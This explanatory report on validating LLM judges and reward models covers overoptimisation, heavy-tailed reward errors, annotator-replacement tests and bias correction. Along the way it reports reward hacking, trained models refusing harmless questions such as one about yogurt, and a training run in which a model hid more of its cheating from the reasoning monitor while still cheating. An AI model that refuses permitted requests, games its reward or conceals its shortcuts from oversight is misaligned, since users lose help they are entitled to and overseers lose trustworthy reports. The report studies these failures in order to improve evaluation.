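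In the simple normal model, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures equals its correlation. GPT-5 would therefore capture 47% based on the overall correlation, or 27% based on the within-prompt correlation. It captured 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Ties explain some of the remaining loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Those figures come from choices between two answers, and some pairs included a deliberately bad one, which made the task easier. The advantage was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. Landesberg also took the reference scores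 as given, so the 61.2% is a share of the possible gain in those scores, not necessarily in helpfulness.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The invented fault produced one fixed error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with no upper limit. They write the score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true utility and *X* is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a power law is heavy-tailed.

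Suppose the utility *V* is standard normal, the error is independent of it, and the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³. The company accepts only answers scoring above a threshold *t*. For large *t*, the expected utility of an accepted answer is about 3/*t*, which is 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.1 at a threshold of 30. A stricter threshold makes the accepted answers worse on average, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from high utility. If the error were normal with the same spread as the utility, each would account for about half of a high score, and the expected utility at a threshold of 10 would be about 5.

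Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if error and utility are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, expected utility falls back to its original average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit. The theorems require slightly stronger conditions on the tails than the plain definitions of heavy and light.

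Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by KL divergence, the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over the new model's outputs, where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to an output. This penalty can fail with heavy tails. For example, a new model that receives a reward of one million on one output in 100,000 adds 10 to its average reward. If the original model receives that much with probability 10⁻¹⁸, as it would under the 1/*x*³ tail, the KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003. Under an exponential tail, the same increase would require a KL divergence of about 10. A heavy tail therefore allows a model to gain a very large average reward without gaining utility, while remaining almost identical to the original. This result does not require independence.

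Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards of two open reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for nonsense text that would earn extreme rewards. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models, although both are small by current standards. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure.

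Light tails are less reassuring if errors depend on quality. In the example with one faulty answer in 200, no error exceeds 7 points, so the errors are light-tailed. Helpfulness still collapses because the large errors occur in bad answers. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

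### What low error and high correlation guarantee

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a reward model's low average error on its data limits regret, the amount by which the optimised policy falls short of the best possible one.

Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of answers with true rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the reward model's average error, weighted by how often each answer appears in the data. If an answer appears with probability *p*, the model can be wrong about it by as much as ε/*p*. If the worst answer's probability is smaller than ε, the model can rate it above all the others while keeping its average error at ε. A policy that maximises the model's reward will then choose the worst answer.

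If every answer appears with probability at least *p*, the same argument guarantees that regret cannot exceed ε/*p*. But for 1,000 equally common answers, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0001. A chatbot can write far more than 1,000 answers, so the guarantee is of little practical use. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for sequential decisions, and also prove that low average error can still allow high regret, even when training penalises departures from the original policy. This worst-case result shows that harmful reward models with low error exist, but not that training usually finds one.

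Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use correlation instead, in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the original chatbot. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy had. To see how much protection a correlation *r* gives, write the standardised score as

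*S* = *rC* + √(1 − *r*²) *N*,

where *N* is uncorrelated with the construct. Let χ² be the average squared value of *w* − 1 under the reference policy, where *w* is how many times more common the new policy makes an outcome. The new policy can raise the average of *N* by at most √χ², so

gain in *C* ≥ [gain in *S* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*.

This holds for any distribution, provided the new policy produces only outputs that the reference policy sometimes produces. For best-of-*n* selection on scores without ties, χ² = *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1, which is 49.3 for 100 answers. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.6, the lower limit on the gain is (2.51 − 0.8 × 7.02)/0.6, or about −5.2, so the correlation alone doesn't rule out a large loss.

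| Answers per prompt | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in construct, *r* = 0.6 | Correlation needed to rule out a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.42 | none | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | none | 0.93 |

A correlation of 0.6 guarantees some improvement for up to seven answers per prompt. With more than seven, the company needs an assumption about how the judge behaves at high scores, such as the joint normality used to calculate the gain of 1.50.

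Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The heavy-tailed example shows why this could help. Raising an outcome's probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 gives a KL divergence of only 0.0003 but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

Low regret also requires the policy to learn something in the time available. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an inaccurate one. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but the speed of learning also depends on how much the rewards vary across the outputs the policy currently produces.

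Suppose a policy gives equal probability to three answers with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model A scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it orders every pair correctly. Model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it gets one pair in three wrong. If the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, a small training step improves expected quality in proportion to the sum of

*p*²(*q* − average *q*)(*r* − average *r*),

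where *p* is an answer's probability, *q* its quality and *r* its reward. This is 0.0011 for A and 0.05 for B, so the less accurate model initially improves the policy 45 times as fast. Multiplying all of A's rewards by 50 would fix this case, but it would not fix a model whose rewards are bunched together on some prompts and spread out on others. The theorem concerns gradient-based training over a limited time. It doesn't make B's ordering mistake harmless, since the policy could eventually learn a mistake about which answer is best.

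### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers can observe overoptimisation directly only if they know the true value of outputs that no one has labelled. Gao, Schulman and Hilton got around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on pairs of outputs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

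The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. Proxy models that were larger or trained on more labels generally had better coefficients.

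In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2 with a gain of 1. This corresponds to about 150 answers per prompt, because the KL divergence of best-of-*n* selection is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 10,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.81. The simple normal model has no such peak, so something worse than ordinary noise must have affected the proxies at high scores.

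In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given distance from the original model, and acted much like early stopping. The gold model is itself a learned evaluator, so the experiments measure how a proxy departs from the source of its labels and do not detect errors that the two share. If both overrated confident nonsense, for instance, the gold score would rise along with the proxy score.

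*RewardBench 2* compares a reward model's benchmark accuracy with results on real tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. In the selection test, 113 reward models each chose the answer they scored highest from 16 written by one language model. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the chosen answers. This is good evidence that accuracy helps under mild optimisation, although a high correlation is easier to achieve when the reward models range from poor to excellent.

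Benchmark accuracy was a weaker guide to the results of training. The team trained the same starting language model separately with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a comparison model trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models that performed about as well as the comparison model.

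The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Performance dropped sharply when the two came from different model lineages, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were therefore of little use for this training. The team reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so these results would not show a later decline like the one Gao and colleagues observed.

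### A refusal to discuss yogurt

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives an example of what optimisation can uncover in a reward model. The researchers trained language models to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, with a separate reward model for each. Both reward models were trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. Lee and colleagues then rescored the language models' responses with reward models that they had not used in training.

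When harmlessness had most of the weight, the trained models refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the held-out one penalised them. This problem affected every training method in the comparison.

The held-out model is also a learned evaluator, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In this example the training reward model is wrong, because an ordinary answer about yogurt is harmless and refusing is no safer. It probably learned to score refusals highly because refusing is often the better response to the harmful requests in its data. The problem did not arise on a second dataset, BeaverTails, because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. A validation study that used only such prompts could not distinguish a model that detects harm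 from one that detects refusals.

A feature like this can also raise agreement with held-out labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models to predict the HH-RLHF preferences. Using the text alone, all ten had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four features, one of which marked refusals, raised the best result to 0.84. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, so the refusal feature cannot explain the whole gain. But if it improves accuracy on existing labels at all, it also rewards a policy for refusing more.

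How the policy learns from the reward model also matters. One method in Lee and colleagues' comparison, Rewards-in-Context, fine-tunes a language model to produce responses with chosen reward values. It did well on the reward models it had learned from, but its performance collapsed on the held-out ones. Lee and colleagues' own method outperformed the others on both sets.

### Penalising the words, not the cheating

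Optimisation can also make a measure of cheating unreliable. Reasoning models generate written reasoning before they answer. When a model is about to take a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, this reasoning often mentions it, so developers can easily estimate how often a model cheats by counting such mentions.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened to this measure in a small training run outside any production model. The training process could see the model's written reasoning, so the pressure against cheating also applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2%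 to 36.4%.

At the start of this run, the model mentioned 89% of its cheating in its reasoning, so a validation study would have found the measure quite sensitive. If cheating rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned cases rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned cases fell from 89 to 80, a drop of only about 10%. The 61% drop in vocabulary was therefore misleading even as a measure of open cheating.

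In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence is limited to two small runs, and the features of the solutions are only indirect signs of cheating.

### Do fresh labels solve the problem?

A developer could reply that people can label the chatbot's current answers, and the judge can be retrained on those labels, as often as needed. In the example with one faulty answer in 200, this would work well at first. About 20 of 50 winners of best-of-100 selection would exploit the fault, so raters would notice it immediately, whereas a sample of 50 ordinary answers would have only a 22% chance of including even one that does.

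Research on robots gives some support for this reply. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for robots overrate bad behaviour because their training data contains few real failures. They compared three such models with human judgements of pairs of robot videos. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was to pick up and place objects, but on only 52% to 62% when it involved using tools. In one video, a robot that had been told to lift a lid without touching the bowl knocked the bowl, and all three models' rewards kept rising.

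Giving one of the models videos of real failures, without retraining it, brought its judgements closer to people's and reduced serious overrating. Tian and colleagues did not then train robots against the improved model, so the result shows that labels on failures help, but not that relabelling can keep up with optimisation.

Selection narrows the range of scores, which can make the correlation with fresh labels misleading. In the simple normal model, the correlation between score and helpfulness is 0.6 among ordinary answers but only 0.31 among the winners of best-of-100 selection, even when the judge has no fault. A developer who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had learned to exploit the judge. Comparing the winners' average helpfulness with the expected 1.50 is a better test, since the fault would reduce that average to 0.12.

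The new evidence also holds only while the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. Suppose retraining removes the first fault, but one answer in 10,000 exploits a second. With 100 answers per prompt, the second fault affects about 1% of prompts, and a check of 50 winners would probably miss it. With 10,000 answers per prompt, it affects 63%. A check that finds no fault at one level of optimisation is therefore weak evidence about a higher level, and the company wanted a judge because people can't label every answer.

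More labels help least when the optimised answers fool the raters. If raters accept a wrong answer as helpful, each new round of labels trains the judge to keep rewarding it.

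## When is agreement with labels enough, and what should be added when it is not?

Many people want a learned evaluator to predict only what its labels record, and for them high agreement with held-out labels may be enough validation. If they only want to know whether raters would approve of something, for example, it doesn't matter if the raters were fooled. It matters only to someone who wants to measure more than approval.

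### When the label is all that matters

Agreement with held-out labels is enough in the simplest case, where the evaluator is meant to predict the labels themselves. For example, a platform where people vote between chatbot answers might want to predict next week's votes. A reward model that matches 75% of held-out votes should predict about 75% of the new ones, if similar people vote on similar answers. That agreement is no longer enough if the platform presents the predictions as a ranking of accuracy or trains a chatbot to win votes.

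Agreement is also enough for a forecast on similar data. An insurer could reasonably set next year's budget with the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, whether the algorithm responded to illness or to access to care, as long as patients, prices and access stayed much the same. Health systems used the algorithm for more than forecasting costs when they relied on it to decide who needed extra care.

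In other cases a decision depends only on the labelled outcome. Suppose a lender cares only whether borrowers repay, and its labels record exactly that. Held-out agreement is the right test for applicants like its past borrowers. But the lender has no labels for the people it turned down, so held-out agreement is weak evidence about whether they would repay. The lender would also need other evidence if it started to care about hardship, since some borrowers repay by going without necessities.

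In other cases, agreement with labels is the right standard if users would have no complaint about an evaluator that matched every future label perfectly. If they would still worry that the labels were wrong or incomplete, better agreement cannot remove that worry.

### Can a judge take a rater's place?

Even where agreement is the right standard, someone has to decide how much is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can replace a human rater. The procedure needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

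1. Leave out one person, say Ana. For each item, compare how closely Ana and the LLM each match the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the LLM.
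4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana does better on 20 of 100 items, the LLM does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ana then does at least as well as the LLM on 85% of items, and the LLM does at least as well as Ana on 80%. Calderon and colleagues set the margin ε at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If Ana is an expert, the LLM wins (*p* ≈ 0.007), even though she did slightly better. If she is a crowdworker, the LLM does not win (*p* ≈ 0.2). Passing therefore means that the LLM is good enough for its price, not that it is better than a person.

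Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark that made "as good as another human" a standard argument for LLM judges. The average MT-Bench item had labels from only two experts, so the failure may be partly due to having too few labels. When rating images of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested passed on colour but struggled with shape, including asymmetry.

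A poor judge can also score well under this procedure. On the summaries in SummEval, Mistral 7B's ratings correlated only 0.12 with people's, the lowest of the six, yet on average it did at least as well as a human rater on the largest share of items. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels, which can inflate this share just as they inflate percentage agreement.

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which crowdsourced datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, alpha with the LLM included must be significantly above 0.56.

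Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47.3%) with each model's best prompt. On one dataset of images with independently known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were here (94% of images).

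An LLM can pass the test when all raters are pooled but fail for some groups of raters. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four LLMs passed with all raters pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The test also becomes uninformative when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

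### Correcting an average

A company may not need a judge that can replace a person on every item. If it only wants an average, such as the share of its chatbot's answers that are correct, it can measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this with a valid margin of error. Let *f* be the judge's score and *Y* the human label. With *N* unlabelled items and *n* labelled ones,

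estimate = average of *f* on the unlabelled items − average of (*f* − *Y*) on the labelled items

95% margin = 1.96 × √(Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*).

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts then check another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The judge accepts 14 that the experts reject and rejects 4 that they accept. Its acceptance rate is too high by (14 − 4)/200, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 75%.

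| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| Experts alone, 200 answers | 75% | ±6.0 points |
| Both, with the correction | 75% | ±4.2 points |

The judge alone gives the most precise result, but its margin of error does not include the judge's bias. With the correction, the 200 expert labels give about the same precision as 413 would without a judge.

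Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar savings in real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it. To show that deforestation had occurred in the Amazon, they needed 21 labelled plots of land with the method and 35 without it. In each of their applications, treating the model's predictions as correct produced an interval that missed the true value.

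The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population, and that the evaluator wasn't trained on either. The company would therefore need new expert labels if its chatbot or customers changed. With a poor evaluator, the margin of error can be wider than it would be using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the evaluator's scores less weight. Neither method corrects individual scores. After the correction, the company knows that about 5% too many answers passed, but not which ones, so it still can't rely on the judge to choose which answer to send to a customer.

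### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that any correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

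The company's judge agreed with the experts on 91% of answers, while the chatbot was right on 75%, so the limit did not apply and the saving in expert labels could slightly exceed half. Now suppose a new chatbot is right on 95% of answers and the judge still agrees with the experts on 91%. Each expert label used with the judge can then be as informative as 1.48 expert labels alone, but only if the judge catches every wrong answer and all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. If it misses half of the wrong answers at the same 91% agreement, the figure falls to 1.12.

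High agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge that accepted a random 95% of this chatbot's answers would, on average, agree with the experts on 90.5% of them and have no bias, but its verdicts would be useless because they would not depend on what the answers said.

Agreement with labels also does not guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 plus 10 more, and Model B is right on the same 80 plus 15 more. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer. Model A therefore matches the judge on 90 questions and Model B on 85, so the judge ranks Model A first even though Model B is right more often. If the judge's verdicts agree with the labels on 85% of each model's answers, its score for either model could be up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions,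 only a gap of more than 30 points between the models would guarantee the right order.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the saving nearly always stayed below a factor of two, and the exceptions were models weaker than the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than answering, or if developers can train a specialised evaluator. The proof also covers crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

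### Errors that the labels share

All three results use human labels as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their test, the ideal judge for categorical labels gives the majority vote on every item. If most raters accept a polished but wrong answer, the ideal judge accepts it too, and a judge that correctly rejects it loses points. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that an LLM shares with its human raters.

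Prediction-powered inference has the same limit. It removes the judge's average error from the estimate, but not the average error in the labels. If the experts wrongly accepted 5% of the answers, the true share of correct answers would be 70%, which is outside the company's interval of about 71% to 79%. The galaxy labels came from volunteers who looked at images, so strictly the method estimated the share that volunteers would classify as spiral. Dorner and colleagues' bound limits how many labels a judge can save, but the remaining labels may all contain the same mistake.

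These methods are still worth using because they replace a vague claim that a judge "agrees well with humans" with a specific one about how it compares with particular raters. But a claim about helpfulness or health need requires evidence from outside the labels.

### A validation plan

Suppose the company wants to use its judge's helpfulness scores to choose between two versions of a chatbot that answers billing questions. It first has to write down what it means by helpful and what it will do with the score. If it defines a helpful answer as one that lets the customer finish the task correctly without further help, a friendly tone counts only when it helps customers do that.

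Next, the company records who gave each label, what they could see, how long they had, and what they did when two answers seemed equally good. For example, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Agreement with this "ground truth" is therefore mostly agreement with another model. Because the paper reports how the cases were labelled, readers can discount the agreement figure accordingly.

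The company then lists the assumptions between the score and the decision, as Kane recommended, and looks for tests that could prove them wrong.

| Assumption | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge responds to correctness | Experts add an error that would stop the customer finishing | The score often stays the same |
| Length alone does not raise the score | Editors pad answers without adding information | The score rises |
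| Helpfulness is distinct from polish | People and the judge rate both qualities | The judge's helpfulness score tracks people's polish ratings just as well |
| The choice does not depend on one model | A judge from another developer scores the same answers | The two versions change places |
| A higher-scoring version helps customers more | The company follows customers of both versions | They finish equally often |

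The company should set the pass mark before it sees the results, because afterwards it could find an excuse for almost any number. It might require the judge to lower its score for at least 90% of the added errors. If the judge does so for 80 out of 100, it fails, because the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, entirely below the pass mark.

Finally, the company should claim only what the tests support. If the judge passes, the company can say that this version of the judge, with this prompt, picks the chatbot that helps more customers finish billing tasks in English. The company will not have shown that the judge works for medical questions, or for a chatbot that has since been trained on the judge's scores.

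### How the plan compares with other proposals

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers users of LLM judges a more detailed guide than the plan above. Its 45 questions, on five cards, cover the context, the evaluation criteria, prototyping, the final prompt and model, and the evaluation of the judge. In both, users define the concept before they choose a tool. *LLJ Cards* also covers questions that the plan leaves out, such as whose values the criteria reflect, whether anyone should measure the concept at all, and when to retire the judge.

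The cards are more useful for getting a team to explain its choices than for detecting a bad judge. One question is "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?", and a team could answer yes after computing a single correlation. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend difficult test cases and tests for unacceptable behaviour, but the cards don't define what result would count as failure. What counts as "good enough" sensibly depends on the task, but according to the cards, moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art. That standard is weak when the best available judge is poor. A team could use the cards to document its work and the table of tests to decide whether to trust the judge.

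Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, consider data collected for another purpose. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, times when the automated system stopped driving. People have used these reports to compare the safety of the companies' cars, although the companies drove on different roads and reported in different ways. Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches that can undermine such a comparison.

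- Construct: a disengagement is not the same thing as unsafe driving. A cautious company might have more of them.
- Exposure: a car that drives more miles has more chances to crash, and federal crash reports do not adjust for mileage.
- Domain: a record from one city's roads and weather may not apply elsewhere.
- Capture: companies differ in which events they can detect and record.

They propose an "evaluation contract", which states how the data relate to the capability and comparison at issue. They offer no new measurements to show that it works, but the company could apply it directly to customer complaints. Suppose Version A received 40 complaints in 20,000 conversations and Version B received 25 in 5,000. B received fewer complaints but did worse, with 5 per thousand conversations against A's 2. The validation plan needs this check whenever labels come from logs. The comparison is fair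 only if both versions also faced similar questions and gave customers the same chance to complain.

### Do researchers follow such guidance?

The available evidence is discouraging, though mostly indirect. Baltes and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 18 software engineering studies from 2024 that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none could be fully reproduced. Baltes and colleagues also cite a review of 72 security and software engineering papers that found at least one LLM-specific pitfall in every paper, with only 15.7% of the pitfalls discussed in the papers themselves. Both findings predate the guidelines and concern LLM research generally, so they show why guidance was needed but not how many people now follow it.

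For judges, the evidence is mainly researchers' descriptions of their field. Calderon and colleagues write that many studies do not measure how well their LLM labels match human ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that users often assume earlier studies have validated a judge, then apply it to new tasks without checking. These accounts agree, but none includes a count of how often these practices occur.

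### Is full validation practical?

Developers can reasonably object that models change every few months, so a company may have replaced both the chatbot and the judge by the time it has followed its customers for long enough. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to evaluate models on business decisions, reports that adding newer models later becomes impractical without repeating the whole study, because the organisation loses access to the original experts.

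However, the definition of helpfulness, the record of how raters worked and the set of edited answers can all be reused with each new model, and rerunning the judge on the edited answers takes little time. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their replacement test. With three ratings per item and three minutes per rating, that is 15 hours of human work. Following customers takes much more work, and whether a company needs to do it should depend on how it will use the score.

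| Use of the score | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding weak answers for a person to review | A small labelled sample and a repeatability check |
| Choosing between chatbot versions | Fresh labels for both versions, plus the editing tests |
| Training a chatbot | The same, with new labels as its behaviour changes and a measure kept out of training |
| Public claims about helpfulness, or decisions about patients | The full plan, including outcomes |

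The difficulty with this reply is that people tend to find new uses for a score. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how, once LLM judges matched human ratings well enough on many tasks, developers began using their verdicts to compare models, train them and filter data. A check that was adequate for the first use does not show that the score is fit for the others, so the company should consult the table again whenever it finds a new use for an existing score.

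The full plan may be too slow for uses that are both high-stakes and fast-changing. In those cases, the company can keep people in charge of the decision, or keep using an older model until it has tested the new one. It can also make a smaller claim by calling the score a "predicted rater score" instead of "helpfulness". Label agreement is enough to support that claim.
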